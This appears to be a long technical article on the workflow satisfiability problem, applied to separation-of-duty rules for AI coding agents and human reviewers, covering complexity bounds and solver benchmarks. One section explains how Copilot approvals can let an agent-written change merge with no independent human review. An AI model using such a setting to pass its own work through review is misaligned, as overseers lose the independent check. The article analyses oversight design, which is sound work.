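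A repeat of a classic experiment suggests that mixing models helps only partly because programs from different agent systems can still fail on the same inputs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defence program, and found that the programs often failed on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to five agent systems running 23 models, and tested the 48 programs that passed an initial screening on a million inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 34 of the 52 pairs from the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 87 of the 158 pairs from different systems.

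Many of these failures came from one geometrical mistake, and some came from an ambiguity in the specification. A reviewer running on a different model will often misread an unclear request the same way the writer did, so clarifying the request may help more than changing the model. Partial independence was still useful, since majority votes among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs.

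Song's experiment is closer to the release example than voting among programs is, because it compares pairs of reviews. One review by the model that had produced the work and one by GPT-5.4, from another developer, together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. This supports the different-model rule, but two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and Song could not separate the benefit of a different model from that of a more capable one. The comparison may also overstate the mixed pair's advantage, because the scoring program matched reviews against Korean descriptions of the errors, and most of the original model's reviews in that run were in English. A small, cheap model from another developer did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

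Review by a different model can make the result worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote and reviewed solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return either the original or a corrected version.

| Writer | Solved without review | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 | After review by GPT-5.5 |
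|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts but made Claude's worse, breaking 13 correct solutions and repairing 3 wrong ones. A reviewer that can only approve or object would do less direct harm but might still send good work back. In the release example, the different-model rule leaves b1 as the only possible code reviewer, which helps only if model B is good at reviewing model A's code.

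An organisation can test whether its own agents are separate instead of relying on labels. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one is wrong. For two reviewers, a similar measure would be the number of planted errors that both missed divided by the number that at least one missed. The organisation could then treat two agents as separate only if their score is below a chosen limit.

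Such a limit may not sort agents into classes. Agent x might overlap heavily with y, and y with z, while x and z overlap very little. Class constraints cannot express that pattern, so the analyst would have to list the permitted pairs of writer and reviewer and update the list whenever a model changes.

### When the person who asked is also the approver

GitHub does not count the approval of the person who asked Copilot for a change. This rule works like the responsible-human criterion, because it in effect treats the agent and the person who instructed it as one party. It prevents a lone developer who requires approvals from merging Copilot's work, but two developers can approve changes the other requested, as long as the other is available. If the two-person team requires two approvals, it can never merge a change it asked Copilot to write, because only one member's approval counts.

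Once an administrator lets Copilot's approvals count, Copilot can serve as a second approver for a developer working alone. GitHub announced no exception for changes written by Copilot's coding agent. If none applies, Copilot can write a change and supply the required approval, while the approval of the human who requested the change still does not count. Under the responsible-human criterion, nobody independent has then checked the change. Cornelißen (2026) observes in *Copilot darf jetzt Pull Requests freigeben* that a rule requiring one approval checks only the number of approvals, not whether a second person has reviewed the change.

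Cornelißen still sees a benefit for people who work alone. Until now they had either switched off required approvals or bypassed them, and an actual review is better than either. The risk is greater for a team of two, because Ana could now merge Copilot's changes without Ben seeing them. Cornelißen suggests allowing Copilot to approve documentation, tests and translations, but not code for authentication or payments. A human should also approve changes to files that list a project's dependencies, because Copilot's reviewer does not read them. With those limits, only the more sensitive changes would have to wait while Ben is away.

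The team may also have made promises to customers or auditors about review. Copilot's approval does not satisfy a contract that requires approval by "a second person". It might satisfy one that requires only "an approval", but Cornelißen advises asking the auditor before turning the setting on.

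## How hard it is to tell whether the rules can be met

The release example is small enough to check by hand, because its authorization lists permit only 96 assignments. Trying every assignment becomes impractical as workflows grow. With n participants and k steps there can be n^k assignments, so 100 participants and 10 steps can give 10^20. A computer that tested a billion of them per second would take more than 3,000 years. Whether a faster method exists depends on the kinds of rules in the workflow and on whether it has many steps or many participants.

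### Why separation rules are enough to make it hard

Wang and Li prove that separation rules alone make the workflow satisfiability problem (WSP) NP-complete by comparing it with graph colouring. A graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges that each join two of them. The colouring problem is to decide whether a given number of colours is enough to colour every vertex so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour.

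Any such puzzle translates into a workflow. Each vertex becomes a step, each colour becomes a participant, and each edge becomes a rule that the two steps it connects need different participants. Every participant is authorized for every step. Colouring a vertex red then means giving that step to the participant who stands for red, so a colouring is correct exactly when the assignment is valid. Ana and Ben's original policy is equivalent to colouring a triangle with two colours.

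Graph colouring is NP-complete even with three colours, so an algorithm that quickly solved every workflow with three participants and only separation rules could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that no such algorithm exists.

The translation also works in reverse. *Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Workflow Satisfiability in the Presence of Seniority Constraints* points out that a workflow with only separation rules is a list-colouring puzzle, in which each vertex has its own list of allowed colours. Under all seven rules, the release example contains a triangle of steps with only two colours left, h1 and h2.

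### Few steps and many participants

Hard colouring puzzles have many vertices and few colours. Workflows usually have few vertices (perhaps ten steps) and many colours (hundreds of participants), which makes it much easier to tell whether their rules can be met.

Suppose a workflow has k steps and all its rules are separation rules. If a step has at least k authorized participants, the analyst can leave it until last, because the other k − 1 steps use at most k − 1 participants and someone authorized will still be free. Setting aside every such step leaves only steps with at most k − 1 authorized participants each, so there are at most (k − 1)^k assignments to try. For ten steps that is about 3.5 billion, however many participants the organisation has. For an important special case, Crampton and colleagues show how to shrink the problem quickly to one with no more participants than steps.

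A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in the number of steps, k, if some algorithm solves it in time at most f(k) × N^d, where N is the size of the input, f is any computable function, and d is a constant that does not depend on k. The function f may grow very fast, but it depends only on the number of steps. Exhaustive search does not qualify, because its running time is n^k, where n is the number of participants, and k is in the exponent of n. Doubling the number of participants in a ten-step workflow multiplies the work of exhaustive search by 1,024, whereas the bound for an FPT algorithm grows by a factor of at most 2^d, however many steps there are. Wang and Li were the first to analyse the workflow satisfiability problem (WSP) in this way, and they proved that it is FPT when the only constraints are separation and binding of duty.

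### Rules that remain hard

Some rules are hard to check even when there are few steps. For example, an investigation might have k steps that must be carried out by k different people, no two of whom have a conflict of interest. The participants can be represented as vertices of a graph, with an edge between any two who have no conflict. A valid assignment is then a clique of k vertices, meaning a set in which every two vertices are joined by an edge.

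Finding a clique of a given size k is the standard example of a problem that is probably not FPT. W[1] is the class of problems that reduce to it in FPT time, where the new parameter may depend only on the old one. A problem is W[1]-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in W[1]. The hypothesis FPT ≠ W[1] states that no algorithm running in time F(k) × n^c, for any computable function F and constant c, decides whether a graph with n vertices has a clique of size k. According to Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, it plays a role in this field like that of P ≠ NP in complexity theory generally. The lecture slides *Lower bounds for parameterized problems* give another version that is perhaps easier to believe: no such algorithm can decide whether a nondeterministic machine, which may branch at each move, can halt within k moves.

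The conflict-of-interest rule can encode any graph, so the WSP is W[1]-hard in general, as Wang and Li proved. A rule is hard in this sense when it distinguishes between participants irregularly. Separation rules treat all participants alike, and class constraints treat everyone in a class alike. For constraints based on one grouping, Cohen and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time is only a constant to the power k, apart from polynomial factors. They also show that compatible families of rules remain FPT when combined. Rules about which model an agent runs on are therefore not an obstacle.

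How hard it is to tell whether seniority rules can be met depends on the shape of the hierarchy. The problem is FPT when the hierarchy has small treewidth, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree. A tree has treewidth 1. According to the seniority paper, the hierarchy at Royal Holloway, part of the University of London, has treewidth 3, because each of three deans reports to each of three vice principals. The paper argues that most organisations have similarly low treewidth, since few employees have many line managers.

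For an arbitrary hierarchy, the problem is W[1]-hard. The proof reduces from a W[1]-hard variant of the clique problem, in which the vertices are divided into q groups and the clique must contain one vertex from each. Each vertex becomes a junior employee, and each edge becomes a manager who is senior to exactly the two employees it joins. The workflow has one step for each group, which only employees in that group may do. It also has one step for each pair of groups, which only managers senior to an employee in each of the two groups may do. Whoever does a pair's step must be senior to the employees who do the steps for its two groups. A valid assignment therefore picks one employee from each group and a manager for every pair of those employees, which describes a clique. The workflow has q(q + 1)/2 steps, which depends only on q, so an FPT algorithm for seniority rules would give one for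 this clique problem.

### The best running times

Researchers have found two main running times for rules that treat participants alike, ignoring polynomial factors. Crampton and colleagues reached one of them, 2^k, for regular constraints. A constraint is regular if an analyst can check it one participant at a time. More exactly, the constraint permits a division of the steps whenever each participant's share is also a single participant's share in some permitted division. Separation rules and caps on how many steps a participant may do are both regular.

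Cohen and colleagues' algorithm handles all user-independent constraints, a larger family than the regular ones, in time 2^(k log k). The earlier rule that four steps must involve at least three participants is user-independent but not regular, because one participant may do two of the steps only if different participants do the other two.

With logarithms to base 2, 2^(k log k) is the same as k^k. The table leaves out polynomial factors.

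| Steps | Regular constraints: 2^k | User-independent constraints: k^k | Exhaustive search with 100 participants: 100^k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 46,656 | 10^12 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10^10 | 10^20 |
| 20 | about 10^6 | about 10^26 | 10^40 |

The figures for user-independent constraints overstate the difficulty, because these constraints depend only on how the steps are grouped by participant, and k steps can be grouped in fewer than k^k ways. There are 203 groupings for six steps, 115,975 for ten and about 5 × 10^13 for twenty.

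Checking time therefore grows much faster with the number of steps than with the number of agents. Writing out a loop as separate steps can add many of them. Allowing three rounds of writing and code review would lengthen the release from six steps to ten, which is still easy to check. Allowing eight rounds would lengthen it to twenty, and the choice of algorithm would then matter. Speed matters more if participants choose their own steps while a task is running, because the system must then repeat the check at every choice. Crampton and colleagues give this as a reason to want the fastest possible algorithm.

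### Lower bounds that rested on two hypotheses

Until October 2026, researchers had good reason to think that these running times were close to the best possible. Their evidence came from 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of v variables so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Each clause has at most three variables, as in "x is true or y is false or z is true". Trying every choice takes about 2^v operations. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cv). The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) adds that the best possible c approaches 1 as clauses get longer, so no constant c below 1 works for every clause length.

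Crampton and colleagues showed that if ETH is true, no algorithm handles regular constraints in time 2^(o(k)), where o(k) is an exponent that eventually becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of k. Cohen and colleagues used ETH to rule out 2^(o(k log k)) for user-independent constraints. The seniority paper used ETH to show that no algorithm for the general problem is significantly faster than n^k.

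ETH does not rule out smaller improvements, such as reducing 2^k to 2^(k/2). *Tight Lower Bounds for the Workflow Satisfiability Problem* (Gutin and Wahlström, 2015) shows that SETH rules these out too. If SETH holds, no algorithm can run in time 2^(ck) for regular constraints, or 2^(ck log k) for user-independent ones, for any constant c below 1.

The argument for regular constraints needs only two participants. Suppose Ana and Ben must divide k steps, and the policy lists groups of steps that neither may do entirely alone. This is the Set Splitting problem. Earlier researchers had shown that, if SETH holds, no algorithm can solve it in time 2^(ck) for any c below 1. There are 2^k ways to divide the steps, so under SETH no method can be much faster than trying them all.

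### The refutation of ETH

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm, found by one of its models, that refutes ETH. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, describes the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For any fixed clause length, the algorithm takes time 2^(O(v log log v / √(log v))), apart from polynomial factors. As v grows, the exponent falls below any fixed fraction of v, which contradicts ETH. SETH implies ETH, so SETH is also false. Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) independently refutes ETH. An internal Claude model had found its core algorithm ten days earlier without human input. Both companies produced computer-checked proofs.

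The lower bounds for the WSP have therefore lost their support, but nobody has shown them to be false. They had the form "if ETH is true, no faster algorithm exists", so with ETH false, a faster algorithm may or may not exist. A fast algorithm for SAT does not automatically give a fast one for workflows. Fortnow notes that the new algorithm does not help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. Translating workflows into SAT presents a similar difficulty. Using one variable for each pair of a step and a participant takes n × k variables. Writing each participant's number in binary takes only about k log n, but the clauses then get longer as n grows, and the algorithm requires clauses of a fixed length.

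In theory, workflows can now be checked faster if the number of participants is fixed and every rule covers at most a fixed number of steps. The translation then needs only a constant number of variables per step and clauses of fixed length, so the new algorithm takes time 2^(o(k)). Graph colouring with three colours belongs to this group.

The claimed refutation of ETH makes no difference in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the stated running time achieves it only when the variables and clauses number at least 2^131071. On any input that fits in a computer's memory, it tries every possibility. The best algorithms for workflows are as fast as before, because their running times were proved without assuming ETH. The lower bounds mattered mainly to researchers, who used them to judge whether a better algorithm was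 worth looking for.

The classifications also hold if ETH is false. NP-hardness doesn't depend on any unproven hypothesis, and it rules out a polynomial-time algorithm as long as P ≠ NP. W[1]-hardness rules out an FPT algorithm as long as FPT ≠ W[1]. ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], so if ETH is false, there is one less reason to believe FPT ≠ W[1], but it could still be true.

### Rebuilding the lower bounds

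No one seems to have published a repair of the WSP bounds since October, but much of the repair follows from existing results. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) of 1990, which only rules out reducing the exponent of SAT's running time to a fixed power below 1 of the input length, such as its 0.99th power. The new SAT algorithms do not reduce it that far. Many old bounds still hold under SH in a slightly weaker form, but SH is too weak to separate exponents of k and k log k, which is the difference between the two running times for workflows.

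Assuming FPT ≠ W[1] gives a better bound. Molter derives from earlier work that, under this assumption, no algorithm solves satisfiability with clauses of any length in time 2^(o(v)), where v is the number of variables. The bound carries over to regular constraints. A formula can be turned into a workflow with two participants, called True and False, and two steps for each variable x, "x" and "not x", which different participants must do. The workflow also has one extra step that only False may do. Each clause becomes a rule that no participant may do both the extra step and all the steps in the clause. Since False does the extra step, True must do at least one of the clause's steps, which satisfies the clause. The workflow has 2v + 1 steps, so an algorithm that handled regular constraints in time 2^(o(k)), where k is the number of steps, would contradict Molter's bound.

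For user-independent constraints, a reduction that Gutin and Wahlström designed for SETH is still useful. It applies to the k × k Clique problem, in which edges join some of the cells in a k × k grid, and the task is to choose one cell from each row so that every two chosen cells are joined. Exhaustive search takes time k^k. A few days after ETH was refuted, Szeider proposed the k × k Clique Hypothesis, that no algorithm solves the problem in time 2^(o(k log k)).

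The reduction turns each column into a participant and each row into a step that anyone may do. Assigning row 3's step to participant 5 means choosing the cell in row 3, column 5. If that cell has no edge to the cell in row 4, column 2, a rule must forbid choosing both. But a user-independent rule cannot name participants 5 and 2, so Gutin and Wahlström give each participant a marker step that only that participant may do. The rule then forbids any assignment in which whoever does marker step 5 also does row 3's step and whoever does marker step 2 also does row 4's step.

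The resulting workflow has k participants and 2k steps. Doubling the number of steps only roughly doubles k log k, so an algorithm for user-independent constraints that ran in time 2^(o(k log k)) would also solve k × k Clique in time 2^(o(k log k)). Under Szeider's hypothesis, Cohen and colleagues' lower bound therefore holds again.

Szeider introduced that hypothesis recently to preserve bounds of this kind. ETH failed after 27 years of scrutiny, so it is reassuring that FPT ≠ W[1] leads to nearly the same result. Molter proves a lower bound for Permutation Hitting, where the task is to choose one cell in each row and column of a grid so that every set on a given list contains a chosen cell. The marker steps work here too. One rule requires different participants for all the row steps, and another rule for each set requires at least one of its cells to be chosen. A D × D grid becomes a workflow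 with 2D steps, so Molter's bound, which rules out 2^(o(D log D)) time, also rules out 2^(o(k log k)) time for user-independent constraints.

Both bounds based on FPT ≠ W[1] exclude only algorithms for which one can compute how large the input must be before a given saving appears. An algorithm with an explicit formula for its running time would normally meet this condition.

The k × k Clique Hypothesis also restores a bound for the general problem. Molter reports Szeider's proof that the hypothesis rules out finding cliques in time F(k) × n^(o(k)). The conflict-of-interest workflow has as many steps as the clique has vertices, so the same bound applies to workflows with arbitrary relations between participants. The reduction above for seniority rules needs a workflow of q(q + 1)/2 steps to find a clique of size q, so it gives a weaker bound, excluding only an exponent of o(√k) on n.

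None of this restores the precise constants that Gutin and Wahlström obtained from SETH. For regular constraints, a partial substitute is the hypothesis that exhaustive search is nearly optimal for satisfiability with clauses of any length. Brunner and colleagues describe this hypothesis as still open. Because the reduction with True and False uses about two steps per variable, the hypothesis rules out a running time of 2^(ck) only for c below 1/2. For user-independent constraints, the k × k Clique Hypothesis cannot determine the constant in the exponent, because Brunner and colleagues note that a recent algorithm already improves that constant for k × k Clique. It is therefore reasonable to look again for an algorithm that halves the exponent, from k log k to (k log k)/2. For twenty steps, this would cut the worst-case bound from about 10^26 to about 10^13.

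## Algorithms that find a valid assignment or show there is none

The most direct method is to try assignments until one satisfies every constraint or none are left. This is practical for the 96 assignments in the release example, but not for the 10^20 possible with ten steps and 100 participants.

Most of that work is repetition. Suppose all 100 participants are authorized for every step, and one way of dividing ten steps among five people breaks a separation rule. There are about 9 billion ways to fill the five places (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96). Exhaustive search tries all of them, although this division breaks the rule no matter who the five people are.

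### Grouping the steps before choosing participants

Cohen and colleagues avoid this repetition by treating assignments as equivalent if they group the steps in the same way. They call such a grouping a pattern. One participant does all the steps in a group, and each group goes to a different participant. Later algorithms choose the pattern first and then the participants. For the release, one pattern puts the request and the security review in one group and each of the other four steps in its own group, so it needs five participants.

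Either every assignment with a given pattern satisfies a user-independent constraint or none does, so a program can test the pattern once. Karapetyan and Gutin (2021), in *Solving the Workflow Satisfiability Problem using General Purpose Solvers*, set out the simplest algorithm built on this idea:

1. Take the next pattern and discard it if it breaks a user-independent constraint.
2. For each group, list the participants who are authorized for every step in it.
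3. Try to give each group a different participant from its list. If this works, the result is a valid assignment.
4. If it fails, return to the first step. If no patterns are left, the workflow is unsatisfiable.

Ten steps have 115,975 patterns, whether the organisation has 100 participants or 100,000. More participants only lengthen the lists in the second step.

The third step is a bipartite matching problem, which means pairing items from one set with items from another so that no item is used twice. Algorithms that have existed for decades solve it quickly by correcting earlier choices. In the pattern above, only h2 is authorized for both the request and the security review. If the approve step has already been given to h2, a matching algorithm looks for a chain of swaps that frees h2, and finds one by moving the approve step to h1. If no chain of swaps can place a group, no matching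 exists.

The table shows the method applied to the release example, with the rules added in the same order as before. The second column counts the patterns, out of 203, that break no separation rule. The third counts those that can also be matched to authorized participants. The different-model rule is not user-independent, so it affects only the matching.

| Rules in force | Patterns that break no separation rule | Patterns that can be matched | Valid assignments |
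|---|---|---|---|
| Three base rules | 87 | 6 | 16 |
| Plus: code reviewer on a different model from the writer | 87 | 3 | 8 |
| Plus: different participants for the two reviews | 67 | 2 | 4 |
| Plus: approver differs from security reviewer | 52 | 1 | 2 |
| Plus: requester differs from security reviewer | 37 | 0 | 0 |

Thirty-seven patterns satisfy every separation rule, so the organisation could run the release under these rules if it had enough suitable participants. It lacks people and agents who are authorized for the right steps.

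The pattern method saves no work on an example this small, because the release has more patterns than assignments. If each authorization list had ten names instead of two or three, there would be a million assignments but still only 203 patterns.

### Handling the different-model rule

A pattern that shows which steps share a participant is not enough to check a class constraint, because two different participants may run on the same model. Crampton and colleagues therefore add a second pattern that records which steps share a class. Steps with the same participant must have the same class, so the two patterns must be consistent. Six steps have 203 single patterns and 2,471 consistent pairs.

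The matching then happens at two levels. Just before the last rule is added, the release example has both humans in one class. The only participant pattern that works groups the request with the security review. The corresponding class pattern has three parts: write and deploy; code review alone; and request, security review and approve. For each part and each class, the program checks whether members of that class can do the part's steps in the way the participant pattern requires. Agents a1 and a2 can write and deploy, b1 can review the code, and the two humans can do the rest. The program then matches the parts to different classes, which is immediate here.

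Karapetyan and Gutin take another approach, turning a troublesome rule into changes to the authorization lists. Under one type of rule they study, if someone from one set does a certain step, someone from a second set must do another step. The different-model rule is of this type, because if a1 or a2 writes the code, someone other than a1 or a2 must review it. The program splits the rule into two cases. In the first, the write list is a1 and a2, and the code review list shrinks to b1. In the second, neither a1 nor a2 writes the code, which is impossible because nobody else may. So for this release, the different-model rule amounts to removing a1 and a2 from the code review list.

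Karapetyan and Gutin call the number of cases a rule needs its branching factor. If ℓ rules each need m cases, the program may have to try every combination, which multiplies the work by up to m^ℓ. A rule requiring different models needs at most one case for each model that might do the first step. With four models, the extra work from one such rule is trivial, but ten such rules could produce 4^10 combinations, or about a million, and the paired patterns would probably be the better choice. Some rules, including the conflict-of-interest rules that make the general problem W[1]-hard, have no useful limit on the number of cases.

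### Pattern Backtracking

Listing every pattern becomes impractical well before 50 steps, which have about 2 × 10^47 patterns. *Pattern-Based Approach to the Workflow Satisfiability Problem with User-Independent Constraints* (Karapetyan, Parkes and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm called Pattern Backtracking that rejects most patterns before completing them. It adds one step at a time, either to an existing group or to a new one, and checks the rules and the matching after each addition. If either check fails, the algorithm abandons that partial pattern and every complete pattern that extends it.

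The release under all seven rules shows how much this can save. The different-model rule has already reduced the code review list to b1. The algorithm begins with the security review, which appears in more of the remaining rules than any other step.

| Step added | Options rejected | Option kept |
|---|---|---|
| Security review | None | A group of its own |
| Request | Joining the security review breaks a rule | A new group |
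| Approve | Joining the security review or the request breaks a rule | A new group |
| Code review | Joining the security review breaks a rule; nobody is authorized for code review and either the request or the approve step; a new group leaves four groups with only h1, h2 and b1 to do them | None |

The search has now shown that the workflow is unsatisfiable after examining ten partial patterns, without considering who writes or deploys the code. It would have examined 15 if it had taken the steps in the order they happen, starting with the request.

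The choice of step matters far more in larger workflows. Karapetyan and colleagues score each remaining step by how much it is likely to narrow the search, giving the most weight to steps whose rules allow no additional participants. In tests with 40 steps, choosing steps by this score cut the search from about 57 billion partial patterns to about a million. They tuned the weights to the rules in their tests, so an organisation with very different rules might need to retune them.

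Checking the matching at every stage takes little computation because each new step changes only one group. The algorithm keeps the previous matching, removes at most one pair, and searches for a single chain of swaps to repair it. It also never needs to store more than k candidates for a group, where k is the number of steps, since the other groups can take at most k − 1 of them. *Pattern Backtracking Algorithm for the Workflow Satisfiability Problem* (2014) describes an earlier version with a rougher test of the authorizations, which failed to reject some partial patterns that could not lead to a valid assignment.

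The algorithm also needs little memory, because it follows one line of search at a time. The previous best method went through the participants one by one and stored every pattern that those considered so far could carry out. Karapetyan and colleagues give an example with as many participants as steps, no constraints, and everyone authorized for every step except one, which nobody may do. The older method stores a pattern for every possible grouping before it concludes that the workflow is unsatisfiable, which would be about 5 × 10^13 patterns for 20 steps. Pattern Backtracking rejects the forbidden step as soon as it tries to place it.

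### Encoding the problem for a general solver

Most organisations would rather use an existing solver than maintain a special algorithm, and three kinds are suitable. A SAT solver looks for true or false values that satisfy a list of logical clauses. A pseudo-Boolean solver also accepts constraints on sums, such as "at most three of these are true". A constraint solver accepts variables with many possible values. The analyst must translate the workflow into the solver's input format, and Karapetyan and Gutin compare three ways to do this.

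The obvious translation has one true-or-false variable for each pair of step and participant. For example, one variable is true if a1 writes the code. The release needs 30 variables, and the authorization lists immediately make 17 of them false. To require that the writer does not deploy, the analyst adds a clause for each participant, such as "a1 does not both write and deploy". One separation rule therefore takes 500 clauses when there are 500 participants. This translation can express any rule, but it does not show that the participants are interchangeable under the rule. A solver that has ruled out a grouping for one set of participants may have to rule it out again for the next set.

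The second translation keeps those variables and adds one for each pair of steps, 15 in the release. The new variable is true if the same participant does both steps. A separation rule now sets a single variable to false, and a binding rule sets one to true. Further clauses keep the pair variables consistent with each other. For example, if steps 1 and 2 share a participant, and steps 2 and 3 share a participant, then steps 1 and 3 must too. Other clauses connect the pair variables to the participants, so that if two steps share a participant, whoever does one must do the other.

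The pair variables describe a pattern, so the solver can decide which steps share a participant before it chooses any participants. Karapetyan and colleagues prove that these variables can express every user-independent constraint, sometimes very compactly. Consider a rule that at most three participants may do a group of five steps. Of the ten pairs of steps, at most one pair shares a participant if four or five people do the steps, and at least two pairs do if three or fewer people do them. The rule is therefore equivalent to requiring at least two of the ten pair variables to be true.

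The third translation has one variable per step, whose value is the participant who does it. The rule "the writer does not deploy" becomes write ≠ deploy. This translation is the easiest to write and read, but it needs a solver that accepts variables with values other than true or false.

Karapetyan and Gutin tested these translations with the pseudo-Boolean solver SAT4J, Google's constraint solver OR-Tools, and Z3, a solver that combines logic with arithmetic. For each number of steps, they generated 100 random workflows with ten times as many participants as steps. The table gives the largest number of steps for which the median time was under a minute.

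| Solver | One variable per step and participant | With pair variables | One variable per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT4J | 16 | 47 | not supported |
| OR-Tools | 19 | 50 | 41 |
| Z3 | 10 | 43 | 34 |

Changing the translation mattered much more than changing the solver. With pair variables, the weakest solver handled more than twice as many steps as the strongest solver did with one variable for each combination of step and participant. The single-variable translation also did well, although it has no pair variables. Karapetyan and colleagues suspect that OR-Tools creates something like them itself, because it turns each condition that two values are equal into a true-or-false variable.

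Karapetyan and Gutin replaced some of the separation rules with rules that were not user-independent, using the method of splitting into cases. The new rules concerned departments, senior staff or conditional authorization. With pair variables, the solving time hardly depended on which kind of rule they used. When they fixed the number of steps at 18, the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of participants.

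### What the experiments compared

Researchers have very few real workflows to test, so almost all of these results come from randomly generated ones. The usual generator authorizes each participant for between one step and half of the steps. It then adds separation rules and rules that allow at most three participants to share a given set of five steps. These limits conflict with the separation rules, which spread the work among more participants. Separation rules alone would rarely make such a workflow unsatisfiable, because it has so many participants.

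The earliest experiments, run before anyone had tried pair variables, compared special algorithms with SAT4J. *Algorithms for the workflow satisfiability problem engineered for counting constraints* (Cohen, Crampton and colleagues, 2016) tested the method that goes through participants one by one. Crampton and colleagues tested a version of Pattern Backtracking for class constraints, with participants divided into classes of three to seven. Both studies used a laptop with 8 GB of memory and ten participants for every step. When SAT4J failed, the averages include the time it had spent up to that point, so its true averages would be higher.

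| Experiment | Steps | Workflows | Special algorithm: solved, mean time | SAT4J: solved, mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 15 | 48 | 48, 0.6 s | 48, 151 s |
| | 20 | 45 | 45, 21 s | 39, 673 s |
| | 25 | 24 | 24, 1,525 s | 13, 1,488 s |
| Crampton and colleagues | 20 | 70 | 70, 0.06 s | 61, 848 s |
| | 25 | 70 | 70, 1.7 s | 43, 1,056 s |
| | 30 | 70 | 70, 5.2 s | 24, 1,592 s |

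Much of the special algorithms' large lead over SAT4J here came from how the problem was translated for SAT4J. When Karapetyan and colleagues used pair variables in the translation, SAT4J's time grew at about the same rate as Pattern Backtracking's, though Pattern Backtracking was still 10 to 100 times faster. The two halves of the table also cannot be compared directly because their rules differ. Still, the average time of the older method, the one that had to store its patterns, rose more than seventyfold between 20 and 25 steps.

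SAT4J was faster on some workflows with few rules. These workflows have many valid assignments, so a general solver can find one quickly, while the participant-by-participant method generates a great many patterns first. The special algorithm had its biggest advantage on unsatisfiable workflows. With 15 steps, SAT4J took an average of 328 seconds to show that a workflow was unsatisfiable, compared with a third of a second for the special algorithm.

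Pattern Backtracking raised the practical limit from about 20 steps to about 50. Its measured running time for k steps grew roughly as k^(k/13.2), far slower than the worst-case bound of k^k but still faster than exponential. By that formula, checking a workflow with 50 steps takes about 40 times as long as checking one with 40. Adding participants increases the time much less. With 18 steps, the algorithm handled more than 100 million participants in under a second.

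Real workflows are usually much smaller than the ones in these tests. Karapetyan and colleagues tried three from earlier research, with five, seven and nine steps, for trip requests, financial reporting and quality-management budgets. Pattern Backtracking solved a satisfiable and an unsatisfiable version of each, all six in under a thousandth of a second. Cohen and colleagues mention a 13-step loan process at a bank and a 12-step electronic signature process at a law practice.

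Little seems to have changed since the 2021 comparison of solvers. *Workflow Planning under Constraints* (Doros, 2024), a master's thesis from Amsterdam, uses the workflow satisfiability problem to coordinate tasks in fields such as healthcare and manufacturing. The published timings come from processors more than ten years old, so current machines should run the solvers somewhat faster.

### Where the hard workflows are

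How hard a workflow is to check depends on its number of rules as well as its number of steps. When there are few rules, many assignments are valid and a program soon finds one. When there are a great many, conflicts appear after a few steps and the program soon shows that the workflow is unsatisfiable. The hardest cases are in between, where the workflow has very few valid assignments or narrowly fails to have any. The program must then search most of the possibilities to find a valid assignment or show there is none.

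In tests by Karapetyan and colleagues with 40 steps and 400 participants, Pattern Backtracking took longest when about half of the random workflows were unsatisfiable, and became faster as that share rose or fell. Researchers call the change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable a phase transition. Near it, the rules together began to force many pairs of steps to have the same participant or different ones, even where no single rule required it. The release example reaches this state just before the last rule is added, when only one pattern is left and it fixes whether each pair of steps shares a participant.

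Most of the later experiments, including the comparison of solvers, deliberately used workflows from this region, so their results are close to the practical worst case. Every method would have done well on a test set with only a few rules.

Karapetyan and colleagues conjecture, without data, that real workflows may gather there too, because organisations add rules until the work becomes impossible, or start with an impossible set and relax it until the work can be done. This fits how several teams add oversight rules for agents, each checking only that its own rule is workable. If they are right, an organisation cannot assume that its workflows will be easy to solve, although at the usual sizes this does not affect how long it waits for an answer.

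### Choosing a method for 6, 20 or 50 steps

For six steps, exhaustive search is the best choice. It needs only a short program that loops over the authorization lists and tests each rule, and it can handle any rule the analyst can write as a test. A non-specialist can read the whole program. The program can also count the valid assignments and show how many each new rule removes, which is often more useful than a yes or no. With two or three names on each list, exhaustive search remains practical for about 12 steps. With hundreds of names per list, even six steps are too many, and the program should list patterns instead.

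A constraint solver with one variable per step is enough for 20 steps, the number the release would have if the analyst wrote out eight rounds of writing and code review. OR-Tools handled twice as many steps in this form. The rules look almost the same in the program as in the notation, so the person responsible for the policy can compare them. The translation with one variable for each pair of step and participant is a poor choice, since even the best solver reached only 19 steps with it.

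For 50 steps, the analyst should use pair variables or Pattern Backtracking. OR-Tools took a median of one minute on hard workflows of this size. Pattern Backtracking is faster and its code is public, but it was designed for user-independent constraints, so class constraints would need either the paired patterns or splitting into cases.

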